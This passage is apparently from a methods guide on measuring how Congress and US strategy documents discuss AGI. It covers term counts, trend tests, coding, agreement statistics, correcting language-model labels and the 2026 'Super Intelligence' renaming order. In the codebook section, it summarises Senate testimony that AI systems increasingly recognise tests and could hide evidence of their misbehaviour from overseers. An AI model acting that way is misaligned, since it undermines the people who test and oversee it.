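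Finally, a study can divide the number of passages that mention AGI by the number of passages about AI. If AI passages rise from 2,000 to 4,000 and AGI passages from 100 to 200 (invented numbers), the AGI count doubles but its share stays at 5%, which means mentions of AGI have grown no faster than discussion of AI overall. The share can even fall while new committees start to mention AGI, if discussion of chatbots and data centres grows faster, so a study should report both the count and the share.

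### The AI Index and its changing units

The best-known counts of this kind come from the AI Index, an annual report by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). For the *2021 AI Index Report*, the McKinsey Global Institute searched the Congressional Record for the exact phrases "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". An event counted once no matter how many people said the term or how often, and the reading of a bill counted as an event.

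Counting each event once keeps a single long debate from dominating the total, but it also gives a day-long argument the same weight as a stray remark. The US figure is also not comparable with the others in the same report. In Britain and Canada, McKinsey counted each separate remark, so a debate in which ten members of Parliament mentioned AI scored at least ten, while a similar American debate would have scored one. For AGI at the September hearing, the American rule gives 1 and the British rule gives 3, because the British rule ignores abbreviations and only three speaking turns contain the full phrase.

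Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) covered 73 countries plus Hong Kong and Macao, and counted each legislative session once. Mentions of AI rose 21.3%, from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024. Spain supplied 314 of the 2024 mentions, a sixth of the total, while 18 of the 75 places had none. The report does not divide by the number of sessions each legislature held, so parliaments that meet often or publish their proceedings in many small parts will tend to score higher. China's legislature does not publish full proceedings, and its entry is based on one document a year, the premier's work report.

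Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a different unit for congressional attention, the number of witnesses at AI-related hearings. There were 5 in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. The sevenfold rise from 2022 to 2023 cannot be compared directly with the 21.3% figure or joined to it in one series, because the two cover different places and years and use different units. A committee can also double its witness count without holding more hearings by inviting more people to each one.

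### Why counts of "AI" cannot stand in for counts of "AGI"

Most of what legislators say about AI concerns things that already exist, so the 21.3% figure does not show that they are becoming more aware of AGI. At the September hearing they discussed voice-cloning scams, electricity supply, chip exports and the job prospects of IT graduates, and each of these exchanges would count towards a total for AI.

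The AI Index searches for the exact phrase "artificial intelligence", so it would miss a speech that used only "artificial general intelligence". Counts of AI may therefore leave out some discussion of AGI, and they also include a great deal that has nothing to do with it.

Mentions of AI and mentions of AGI could easily move in different directions. In an invented example, the number of parliamentary sessions that mention AI rises 21.3% in a year, from 1,000 to 1,213. Sessions that mention AGI might have risen from 20 to 100 in that time or fallen from 50 to 40, and the AI total would be the same either way. A count of AI mentions can serve as the denominator for the share of AI passages that mention AGI, or as a comparison series.

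### Testing for a change in trend

Small counts can change a lot by chance, such as when a witness falls ill or a committee postpones a hearing from December to January. If AGI came up at 4 of a committee's hearings one year and 9 the next (invented figures), the count would have more than doubled, but that wouldn't be enough evidence to report a surge. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, and 13 such hearings fell at random into two years, a split at least as lopsided as 9 to 4 would occur about 27% of the time.

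A 95% interval shows how uncertain a count is. By the standard method for rare events, the interval runs from about 1 to 10 for a count of 4, and from about 4 to 17 for a count of 9. In the running example, where hearings that mention AGI go from 30 to 75, the intervals are roughly 20 to 43 and 59 to 94, so the rise is too large to be an accident of scheduling. These intervals are somewhat too narrow, because the method assumes that hearings are independent, whereas a committee may hold a series on one theme or invite the same witness twice.

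Counting mentions makes this problem much worse. In an invented example, 30 hearings mention AGI in each of two years. In the first year each hearing has 2 mentions, for a total of 60. In the second, 29 hearings again have 2 each, but the last is devoted to AGI and has 62, for a total of 120. If the rate of mentions had not changed, a test that treats every mention as an independent event would put the odds of so uneven a split at about one in 100,000. The increase would therefore appear highly significant, even though it came entirely from one committee's unusual hearing.

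Hits cluster like this in real hearings. In the transcript of the June 2025 U.S. congressional hearing, Krishnamoorthi's short explanation of AGI contains three hits within five lines. *Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests* (2023) traces the error to the usual word-frequency tests, which assume that a corpus is a random sample of separate words. But someone who has said "AGI" once is much more likely to say it again. The paper instead proposes a permutation test, which shuffles whole texts between the two groups many times and checks how often chance produces a difference as large as the observed one.

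A quicker safeguard is to report both the share of hearings that mention the term each year and the average number of mentions in those hearings. In the imaginary example, the share stays the same while the average rises from 2 to 4, which indicates that a few hearings with many mentions account for the increase. It also helps to recompute the trend without the hearing that has the most mentions.

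To find out when a trend changed, researchers use a break-point test. The test treats each month as a possible turning point, fits one line to the months before it and another to the months after, and measures how much better the two lines fit than a single line. The month with the largest improvement is the candidate. Because the test tries dozens of months, at least one is likely to look impressive by chance, so the ordinary threshold for significance is too lenient. Researchers interested in a particular event, such as the presidential order of September 2026, can avoid this problem by choosing that month in advance and testing it alone.

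The fitted lines must be allowed to slope, because a test that compares only two flat averages will find a "break" in any steady rise. It would find one even for a term that has become more common at the same pace since 2023, with no turning point.

Clumping makes these tests less reliable too. *Change-point analysis of textual data* (2026) tried several ways of setting the threshold on simulated documents in which words clump, and all but one raised false alarms more often than they were supposed to. The exception builds its artificial histories by resampling whole documents, which keeps the clumps in each one intact. For Congress, that means resampling whole hearings. Missing prints can also create a false break in the latest months.

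A real break in the AGI series may still have nothing to do with AGI. Perhaps Congress held more hearings on all kinds of technology. Comparison terms help to check this, and "quantum computing" is a reasonable choice because it is also a heavily promoted technology and a subject of rivalry with China. If hearings that mention AGI rise from 30 to 75 while those that mention quantum computing rise from 40 to 60 (invented figures), the AGI count has grown 2.5-fold and the quantum computing count 1.5-fold, so AGI has grown about 1.7-fold relative to quantum computing. News about quantum computing can also change its count, so it is safer to choose three or four comparison terms, and to choose them before looking at the results. "Adjusted gross income", spelled out in full, is also useful to include, because if it rises and falls in step with "AGI", the tax filter is not working.

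## Coding what speakers mean and when they expect AGI

Counting terms does not distinguish Nicol Turner Lee's doubts about AGI at the September 2025 hearing from Samuel Hammond's assurance that company leaders are "deadly serious" about building it. To separate such passages, someone has to read and label each one, which researchers call coding. The written rules for labeling are called a codebook.

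### A codebook for a single passage

Coders apply the codebook below to one speaking turn, or one paragraph of a written document, at a time. They also read the text before and after it, because a turn such as "Yes, I agree" is unclear without context.

| Field | Possible codes | Rule for hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | own, reported, unclear | "Experts warn" is reported, even though the speaker chose the experts |
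| Stance | endorses, doubts, neither, unclear | silence about a reported claim is "neither", not agreement |
| Definition | given, not given | copy the words; "powerful AI" is a description, not a definition |
| Threat referent | rival state, misuse, the AI system itself, other harm, none, unclear | record every referent, and a main one only if the speaker ranks them |
| Policy demanded | the demand in a few words, or none | a rhetorical question counts if its answer is obvious |

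Voice and stance need separate fields because people often report a claim in order to agree with it. The rule on rhetorical questions matters because members of Congress phrase many of their demands as questions. Liu reports that at the "Rogue AI" hearing of September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley asked why Congress shouldn't treat liability for damage by AI as "a standard doctrine of American law", then answered that if you break it, you pay for it. A coder should record this as a demand for developer liability.

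Here are the codes for four passages. The first three come from the transcript by the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, and the last from Kokotajlo's Senate testimony a year later.

| Passage | Voice | Stance | Definition | Threat referent | Policy demanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mace, opening: "Some experts warn we are just a few years away" from AGI or the singularity | reported | neither | not given | none | none |
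| Turner Lee: is "far more skeptical of AGI" and of existential threats, since too little is known | own | doubts | not given | the AI system itself, which she doubts | guardrails that protect consumers |
| Mace, later: AI "can hack every system, every grid everywhere all at the same time" | own | endorses, with "potentially" | not given | unclear | none |
| Kokotajlo: companies are racing to build AI "better than the best humans at everything" | own | endorses | given | the AI system itself | more transparency, less computing power for automating AI research |

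Two remarks by Nancy Mace at one hearing get different codes, which is a good reason to code passages before drawing conclusions about people. The second remark is hard to code because Mace had asked Hammond for his biggest concern and he named two, losing control of AIs and the spread of powerful capabilities to people who would misuse them. Her reply could refer to either, so the codebook allows "unclear" to keep coders from having to guess. The remark contains none of the eight search terms from the previous section, so a coder would find it only by reading the whole exchange.

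Kokotajlo's passage could be miscoded for a different reason. He names Anthropic and OpenAI as the racers, and his five-minute talk doesn't mention China, which the word "race" usually implies in Washington. He fears that the companies will put AIs in charge of building the next AIs, until the humans resemble a board of directors overseeing a company staffed entirely by machines. He expects misbehaviour to become harder to spot because AIs increasingly recognise tests, their written reasoning is becoming less informative, and they are getting good enough at hacking to hide the evidence. His second demand is unusually specific. He said the two companies use around half their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested cutting that to, for example, 10%.

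### Recording a timeline claim

Timeline claims need a separate record. The last column below shows whose claim it is, because speakers often repeat someone else's. A full record would also give the document and page.

| Speaker | Milestone | Date | Probability | Hedge | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mace | AGI or the singularity | "a few years" | none | "some experts warn" | unnamed experts |
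| Mace | the singularity | "decades" | none | "if it is even possible" | other unnamed people |
| Hammond | transformative AI | end of 2026 or early 2027 | none | "as soon as" | Jack Clark of Anthropic |
| Hammond | the singularity, as AIs that build their own successors | this decade | none | "I think" | himself |
| Hammond | human-level AI | 2029 | none | "I tend to lean" | himself, following the writer Ray Kurzweil |
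| Kokotajlo | automation of the whole AI research process | by the end of 2028 | about 50% | "I personally would guess" | himself |

Mace's opening statement mentions two timelines for AGI, "a few years" and "decades", but she gave no forecast of her own and said that nobody knows for certain. A coder who recorded only one of these timelines would misclassify her as either a believer in short timelines or a sceptic.

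People can check Kokotajlo's forecast in January 2029, though a single outcome can't prove a 50% forecast right or wrong. The forecast is easy to miscode as "Expert tells Senate AGI will arrive by 2028." That version omits the probability, when Kokotajlo thinks it about equally likely that the milestone will come later or never. It also replaces his milestone, automating AI research, with AGI. He described this automation as the companies' plan for reaching superintelligence, but his talk gave no date for superintelligence or AGI, so the correct entry for his AGI date is a blank.

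The milestone field should record both the speaker's word and what the speaker means by it. Hammond said "singularity" and Kokotajlo didn't, but Hammond explained the word as AIs that can build their own successors, which is close to what Kokotajlo was forecasting. Sorting claims by label would separate these two and group Hammond's date with claims about something else.

Coders need to convert relative dates to calendar dates, counting from the day of the hearing. At a hearing on 17 September 2025, Mace mentioned people in technology who say "a thousand days or 2,000 days", which means June 2028 or March 2031. "This decade" could end in 2029 or 2030, so coders should record the speaker's words next to any converted date.

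Speakers can also misreport each other's dates. Mace attributed to Elon Musk a prediction of a singularity "as early as 2026". Hammond called that "a pretty aggressive expectation" and put it within this decade instead. Minutes later Representative John McGuire told Hammond, "you said you think singularity, based on your experience, will be 2026". He then asked the other witnesses for their dates, and Turner Lee replied that it would take longer. Coders who relied on McGuire's statement would give Hammond a forecast he had declined to make. They might also read Turner Lee as disagreeing with Hammond, even though she had rejected only the 2026 date, which Hammond had also rejected.

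### Do two coders agree?

If two careful people apply the codebook separately and get different labels, the results depend on who did the coding. Suppose two coders label 100 passages by whether the speaker endorses the prospect of AGI.

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 20 | 10 |
| Coder A: no | 10 | 60 |

They agree on 80 of the 100, but some of that agreement would occur even if neither had read a word. Each coder says yes 30% of the time. Two people who handed out labels at random at that rate would both say yes in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of cases and both say no in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, so they would agree 58% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how far the coders got beyond chance, as a share of the distance available:

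*kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.52*

Another common measure, Krippendorff's alpha, can be used with more than two coders and is 0.53 here. As a rule of thumb, Krippendorff recommends at least 0.80, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions, so this codebook isn't ready.

Kappa matters most for rare codes, such as endorsements of AGI, because a high percent agreement on a rare code is very little evidence of reliable coding. Suppose two coders each read 100 passages. Both say yes to 2 and no to 94, and they disagree on the other 4, with each coder saying yes to 2 of them. They agree 96% of the time, but chance agreement is about 92%, so kappa is only 0.48.

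When agreement is low, coders usually go through their disagreements, rewrite the rules that caused them and code a fresh sample, since they have already discussed the old one. Kappa should be reported separately for each field because an average would hide differences between them. Coders will probably agree much more often on whether a speaker gave a definition than on the threat referent. High agreement doesn't make the labels right, since two coders can make the same mistake, such as recording Kokotajlo as forecasting AGI for 2028.

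### Coding by language model

A language model can apply the codebook to every passage in the corpus for a few dollars, and the newest evidence on whether it codes as well as a person is encouraging. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took classification tasks from 14 published political science studies. They gave 100 texts from each to 13 models and also coded the texts themselves, without discussing difficult cases. Recent models agreed with the three humans about as well as the humans agreed with each other. The models also tended to disagree on the same texts that divided the humans, and clearer rules raised agreement among humans and between humans and models. One of the 14 tasks, chosen because it was hard, was similar to coding a threat referent: identifying "climate securitization", roughly the treatment of climate change as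 a security threat.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) reported less favorable results. Top models fell short of human experts in three specialist domains, and extra reasoning techniques helped little. The study tested older models on tasks that required expert knowledge, which may explain most of the difference. Most of the codebook above requires only careful reading, but for the milestone field the coder has to know that automating AI research and reaching AGI are different events, so people should check that field more thoroughly.

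The labels a model assigns also depend on the definition in its instructions. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, had three models label the same texts under competing published definitions of six concepts, including terrorism and protest. Switching definitions changed between 2.9% and 61.0% of the labels, depending on the concept and the model, while rewording a definition changed 1.4% to 22.2%. The 61.0% figure is a special case because those texts were single sentences that lacked facts some of the definitions required. But switching definitions had a larger effect than rewording for every concept and every model. When one project's updated definition of protest replaced its earlier one, the share of texts that qualified fell by 1.7 to 8.5 percentage points. A study of Congress that changed its definition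 of AGI between 2025 and 2026 could therefore show a trend even if what speakers said had not changed.

Language models can label text accurately and still lead researchers to wrong conclusions. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than another's. It then compared each result with the result from human labels. Even the best models led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and the smallest did so about half the time. Errors were most common when a result was close to the threshold for statistical significance. Some tasks with very accurate labels still produced many wrong conclusions, probably because the mistakes fell unevenly between the groups being compared.

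No style of prompt offered much protection. The prompts' length and use of examples accounted for less than 1% of the variation that Baumann and colleagues could explain. A researcher who tried every model and prompt and reported only the most convenient result could have found a "significant" difference for 94% of the hypotheses for which no real difference existed. Researchers should therefore choose the model and prompt before seeing any results, and report every combination they tried. The models that Baumann and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, so today's would probably do better. It is unknown how much better, because Nakamura and colleagues mainly compared labels, not the conclusions that people draw from them.

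Running several models and taking a vote helps less than it seems. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026) points to research showing that widely used models share political leanings, often somewhat left of centre, so five models that agree about a Republican senator can't be counted as five independent coders. Removing names and parties from the passages before coding would reduce the problem, although a model may still recognise a famous quotation.

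### Correcting the model's count

A model's errors don't cancel out when the thing it looks for is rare. To correct for them, researchers code a sample by hand and estimate two rates. Sensitivity is another name for recall. Specificity is the share of irrelevant passages that the model correctly leaves alone. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

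*true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

Suppose a model flags 12% of passages as endorsing AGI, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 (all invented figures). The true share is (0.12 + 0.9 − 1) ÷ (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.02 ÷ 0.7, or about 2.9%. In a corpus of 1,000 passages, about 29 endorse AGI, and the model correctly flags 23 of them. It also wrongly flags a tenth of the other 971, which adds 97 for a total of 120. The raw figure is about four times the true share, even though most people would call the model accurate. With these error rates, the model will overcount whenever the true share is below a third.

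The corrected figure is also sensitive to small changes in specificity. If specificity were 0.88 instead of 0.90, the estimate would fall to zero, and at 0.92 it would be 5.6%. Suppose the model labelled 10,000 passages, and the hand-coded sample contained 100 relevant passages and 400 irrelevant ones. Lee and colleagues' 95% interval would run from 0 to about 7%. With 2,000 irrelevant passages in the sample, it would narrow to roughly 1% to 5%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from specificity, so extra hand-coding should go to irrelevant passages.

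The formula also divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when that number is small. At a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.5, the divisor is 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share becomes a ten-point error in the result.

The correction fails when relevant texts are very rare. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which looked for mentions of pregnancy in police reports of car crashes, notes that when about one text in a thousand is relevant, the corrected count is meaningless unless specificity is near-perfect. That study screened the reports first and applied the correction only to the hits, of which about 78% were relevant. The same approach suits hearings, with a search for the terms first and the model then coding only the hits.

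As with a term search, coding error rates can differ between years or parties. If they do, applying the same correction to every year or party will leave a false difference between them.

### Combining model labels with expert labels

Design-based supervised learning, which *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced, deals with such uneven errors. The model labels every passage, and experts label a random sample in which each passage had a known chance of selection. In its simplest form, each sampled passage then gets a corrected value:

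*corrected value = model's label + (expert's label − model's label) ÷ chance of selection*

The other passages keep the model's label. If the model labeled a checked passage 1, the expert labeled it 0 and the chance of selection was one in ten, the corrected value is 1 − 10 = −9. That value makes no sense for a single passage, but it also makes up for similar mistakes in the passages that nobody checked. Suppose the model flags 120 of 1,000 passages, and experts read a random 100. The model had flagged 12 of these, but the experts find 4 relevant. The model overcounted by 8 in a tenth of the corpus, so the corrected total is 120 − 80 = 40. Researchers can also use the corrected values in a regression to test, for example, whether Republicans name China as the threat more often than Democrats do. The model's mistakes may differ by party without biasing the result, because the difference shows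 up in the random sample.

The method assumes that the expert labels are correct, which is doubtful for passages as ambiguous as Mace's remark about hacking. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) extends the method by adding two ordinary coders. They label the sample, and an expert then decides the labels for a random part of it, which is more likely to include passages on which the coders disagreed. Passages on which they agreed must also have some chance of selection, since both coders can be wrong. In simulations and in a test on Wikipedia discussions, this cut the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the expert's labels, provided the ordinary coders' labels were somewhat informative.

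Baumann and colleagues found that these corrections greatly reduced false discoveries but could raise the rate of missed effects by as much as 60 percentage points. Using just 100 human labels and no model labels kept false discoveries to around 10%, against 30% to 40% for an uncorrected mixture of the two. Congress has few enough AGI passages that the best plan is often to have people code all of them and use models to find the ones that need a second look.

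### Taking apart "What Washington Says About AGI"

*What Washington Says About AGI*, a blog post from January 2026, scores members of Congress on three scales: how seriously they take AGI, how much they worry about a risk to humanity, and how much China drives their views. Claude Sonnet 4.5 collected the members' statements by web search, and GPT-4o assigned the scores. The post, which cost a few hundred dollars to produce, plots the scores against a measure of each member's ideology.

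Whether members took AGI seriously had no obvious link to their party. Most of the members who worried most about a risk to humanity were Democrats, though the author says the plot looks mostly like noise. Most members mentioned China when they talked about AI, and the most conservative were more likely than the most progressive to talk only about China.

A direct count of the roughly 20 members whom the post names as taking AGI seriously gives 21: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders, an independent. But six of the seven whom the post describes as worried only or mainly about losing a race are Republicans. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time, so this is only weak evidence of a party difference. If the difference holds up, the parties differ in what they fear from AGI but not in how many of their members take it seriously, and only coding the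 threat referent would reveal that.

The author calls the scores noisy and the whole exercise subjective, warns that politicians change their minds, and says that AI wrote much of the code. The author checked every quotation in the post and many others, found at least one minor mistake, and judged a sample of the scores reasonable, but these checks produced no error rate.

The scales also make the scores hard to interpret. On the China scale, 0 means that a member doesn't mention China or thinks it irrelevant, 50 means that China is one motive among several, and 100 means that it is the only motive and the member takes the race seriously. A member who talks about China constantly and about job losses occasionally belongs near 50, as does one who mentioned China once among other motives. The scale measures how exclusive the concern is, which readers could easily mistake for how strong it is.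 The scoring also averages over the answers GPT-4o might have given. If 30 and 90 are about equally likely, the member gets about 60, which matches neither answer.

The September hearing is a small independent test of the post, which describes two of the speakers there, Mace and Representative Eric Burlison, as "only concerned about losing an AI race to China". Mace told Hammond that she saw the danger as AI hacking every system at once. Burlison worried that AI could "devour as much information about you as possible" and turn it into a weapon, and he asked how anyone could trust an AI's values. The word "only" is therefore wrong for both, though a low score on that scale may be fair because neither was predicting human extinction. GPT-4o was also among the models that Baumann and colleagues tested, and it led to wrong conclusions 31% of the time.

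The 151 members without substantial quotations are missing data, and the plots rightly omit them. Some have probably said nothing on the subject, while others may have spoken where the search didn't reach, such as in the middle of a long hearing transcript.

A validated version would use a fixed codebook to code dated passages instead of whole people. Two people who couldn't see the model's scores or the members' parties would code a random sample, and the study would report kappa for each field. It would also have to look for members wrongly left off the list. About 360 members had quotations but didn't make the list. If coders read everything a random 60 of them had said about AI and found 2 who took AGI seriously (an invented result), the list would be missing about 12 people, more than half its present length. A similar check on 30 of the 151 would show whether they were really silent.

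Bills offer a rough outside check on the scores. In the summer of 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill to make AI companies keep the ability to shut their models down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). This fits their scores, since the January post had listed both as taking AGI seriously and worrying about safety. Representative Greg Casar isn't on the January list, but in September he joined Sanders in proposing the ban on superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years (Global News, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*). Either the models missed him or he changed his mind during a year of AI break-ins. Only a second round of coding, with the same rules and dated statements, could show which.

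## Reading national strategy documents, including what they leave out

Congress holds more than a thousand hearings a year, but each US president since 2001 has published only one national security strategy per term, although the law requires one every year. A researcher studying how the government as a whole describes AGI therefore has perhaps ten documents to read, which is too few for a useful trend test. In a set of nine, a single document that mentions AGI raises the share from zero to 11%.

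Several offices negotiate the wording of these texts. In a June 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity, Trump asked for a month's access to advanced models before their release. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Drafters can bargain over words in the same way, but drafts seldom leak. A reader who finds "advanced AI" in a final text usually can't tell whether the drafters preferred that term or settled on it after someone objected to "AGI".

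The drafters also write for several audiences, including their own agencies, Congress, voters, companies, allies and rivals. Stanciuc reports that the copy of the "super intelligence" order Trump posted online carried the signatures of six technology executives beside his own, which an instruction to civil servants doesn't need.

So a single sentence in a strategy can matter more than a hundred spoken mentions, or it can be a compromise that nobody felt strongly about. In Britain's National AI Strategy of September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, the government wrote that it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AGI that does not pursue the aims people intend. It also gave its Office for AI the job of coordinating work across government to assess long-term risks. A word count would rank this commitment below the remarks of one witness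 who used the term repeatedly.

### What to record

For each document, a researcher can work through these steps:

1. Find the previous edition of the same document and mark every sentence on advanced AI that is new, missing or changed.
2. Note whether the wording is in a passage about threats, opportunities or research.
3. Copy any definition, and take it from the operative text instead of the preamble.
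4. Look for an office with a task, a deadline and money. Later, check whether the office did the task.
5. Note whether the government changed between the two editions.

The first step is to compare documents of the same kind. Britain's National Security Strategy of June 2025 covers everything from submarines to energy supplies, so it is not a later edition of the 2021 AI Strategy. If it mentions AGI less, that does not show that ministers stopped worrying about it. It should be compared with earlier British security reviews.

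The last step is included because new governments rewrite their predecessors' strategies, so differences between the US strategies of 2022 and 2025 may reflect a change of party more than a change in views on AI.

### The American texts

The table applies the steps to nine US documents. "AI only" means that the text has no special term for the most capable systems.

| Document | Term for the most capable AI | Main setting | Definition | Office, deadline or money |
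|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Strategy, October 2022 | AI only | opportunity | none | none |
| National security memorandum on AI, October 2024 | frontier AI | opportunity and threat | general-purpose AI near the cutting edge of performance | AI Safety Institute, 180 days for first tests |
| Annual threat assessment, March 2025 | AI only | threat, mainly China | none | none |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | frontier AI | opportunity, with parts on research and threats | none | agencies named, few dates |
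| Genesis Mission order, November 2025 | AI only | research | none | Energy Department, several deadlines, no new money |
| National Security Strategy, November 2025 | AI only | opportunity | none | none |
| National Defense Strategy, January 2026 | AI only | opportunity, in arms production | none | none |
| Order on AI and cybersecurity, June 2026 | advanced AI, covered frontier models | threat and opportunity | a new official category | many tasks, most with dates |
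| "Super Intelligence" order, September 2026 | Super Intelligence | opportunity | the existing legal definition of AI | science adviser, 60 days |

None of the first eight texts names AGI or superintelligence. A search for these terms would find its first match in September 2026, in a text about AI in general. The memorandum of October 2024 comes close to the idea of AGI as a danger in itself without using the term. It gave the AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, a deadline to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests were to cover whether a model could carry out malicious behaviour on its own, and whether it could automate the development of other models with dangerous abilities. Two years later, Kokotajlo warned the Senate about something close to the second item, the automation of AI research.

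The AI Action Plan followed nine months later, under a new president. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the Genesis Mission describes the plan as nearly a hundred federal actions to speed up American AI, build infrastructure and lead abroad. The plan keeps the testing of frontier models but gives cyberattacks and weapons as the main examples of what to test for. Its clearest reference to controlling AI systems is in a research programme for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The difference between the two texts could mean that the government had stopped fearing AI that acts on its own, or that the new drafters disliked their predecessors' vocabulary. In June 2025 the administration had renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety" but keeping the job of testing models.

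The March 2025 threat assessment states that China almost certainly has a strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. The date refers to China's rank, though a careless coder might record it as an AGI timeline. China could overtake the United States without either country building AGI, and either country could build AGI without China taking the lead.

The two national security strategies are the only two documents in the table from the same series. The 2022 edition lists "trusted artificial intelligence" among the technologies the armed forces should invest in, and the 2025 edition lists AI among the technologies that will decide the future of military power. AI became more prominent, but neither edition treats it as a possible danger in its own right. The 2025 strategy appeared in the same month in which Congress ordered the Pentagon to plan for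 AGI, so this omission can't be taken as the view of the whole US government.

### The Manhattan Project comparison

Trump's order of 24 November 2025 launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI, and called for an effort comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. A year earlier, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission had recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. The shared comparison is not enough to show that the White House adopted the commission's proposal.

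The texts describe different projects. The commission wanted Congress to fund a race to AGI, which it said would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". That is closer to superintelligence by the definitions used here. *Executive Order No. 14363. Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) instructs the Energy Secretary to set up and run a computing platform for science, with supercomputers from the national laboratories. The department had 120 days, until 24 March 2026, to catalogue datasets that researchers could use with AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research*. The order presents AI as a field in which America is racing for dominance, so a coder could record a rival state as the threat referent, but nothing in the order depends on a belief that AGI is near.

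The commission's report belongs in a separate category from national strategies in any case. Congressional leaders appoint the commissioners, who advise Congress but run no programme and don't have to find the money or persuade agencies to do the work. Using the term "AGI" therefore commits them to little. In November 2024 a dozen advisers proposed an AGI race, and a study that pooled advisory reports with strategies would have recorded that as the date the US government adopted one.

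### What the order of 29 September 2026 defines and requires

Executive Order 14434 defines "Super Intelligence" by reference to the existing legal definition of AI in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". It sets no minimum level of ability, so it also covers email spam filters.

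Agencies must use the new name in official texts other than statutes, as far as the law allows. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had until 28 November to propose a new definition and any changes to the existing definition of AI. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording for now, and that federal law still covers the same range of technologies.

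The order's explanation of its purpose is much bolder than its definition. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes a passage stating that today's most advanced systems "do much more than imitate" human intelligence and increasingly represent a new era of Super Intelligence. A coder who read only this passage might record a belief that machines are overtaking people, but one who read only the definition would record a change of name. The whole passage is about opportunity, and its themes are American ingenuity, science and medicine.

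The order's deadline is for defining a word, so the order carries less weight than the steps above would suggest from its definition, responsible official and deadline. The name also didn't go through the slow drafting that normally gives a strategy's vocabulary its weight. Trump asked his social media followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to the first. Stanciuc notes that the order cites no other consultation, and that the name went from speech to policy in a week.

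Politico, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), called the order an effort to rebrand the technology amid calls to rein it in. Six days before the signing, Sanders and Casar had proposed banning superintelligence, which Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described as "one type of AI". The White House then applied almost the same term to all AI. Trump may still mean something by it. On 4 December he called the new term more accurate and added that the technology "might be too super" at times and needed a little care. That is a faint sign of concern, from a live remark rather than the order.

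Trump also gave the new name to the "Super Intelligence Force", the body behind the demand for outside safety audits. Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the force and that its members include the vice president and the Treasury secretary. To learn which risks the force is meant to address, a coder has to read its instructions and ignore its title.

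### How the renaming distorts a comparison

The Genesis Mission shows how a false trend can arise. The November 2025 order uses the term "AI". When the Energy Department announced new Genesis awards after the renaming, it said they would advance "the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science". Giella found that half of the 12 projects listed from the department's Office of Science still had "AI" in their descriptions. A researcher who compared the order with the announcement would see a national science programme turn to superintelligence within a year, although the programme is the same.

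Web pages are harder still to date. Wiley reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops voluntary AI standards, is updating its communications to include the new term. A page from 2024 may therefore now contain "super intelligence", so researchers need archived copies that show the capture date. NIST also publishes guidance on the International System of Units (SI), so a search for "SI" on its site will return pages about measurement units.

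Software that collects web pages also collects their menus. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the renaming appeared on a page whose menu still included "Lead the World in AI" and a link to AI.gov. Unless someone removes the menu text, every White House page adds the same hits to the count.

Spelling offers some help, since the order writes the term as two capitalised words and the industry usually writes it as one. Other writers don't reliably keep this distinction. Giella describes the order as introducing "superintelligence", and so does the summary at the top of Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, an article for privacy lawyers that otherwise spells the term as two words. The renaming also began before the order was signed. Kratsios was already promoting "SI" at the UN Security Council on 23 September, six days earlier, so a study that splits its series at the signing will include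 some of the renaming in its "before" period.

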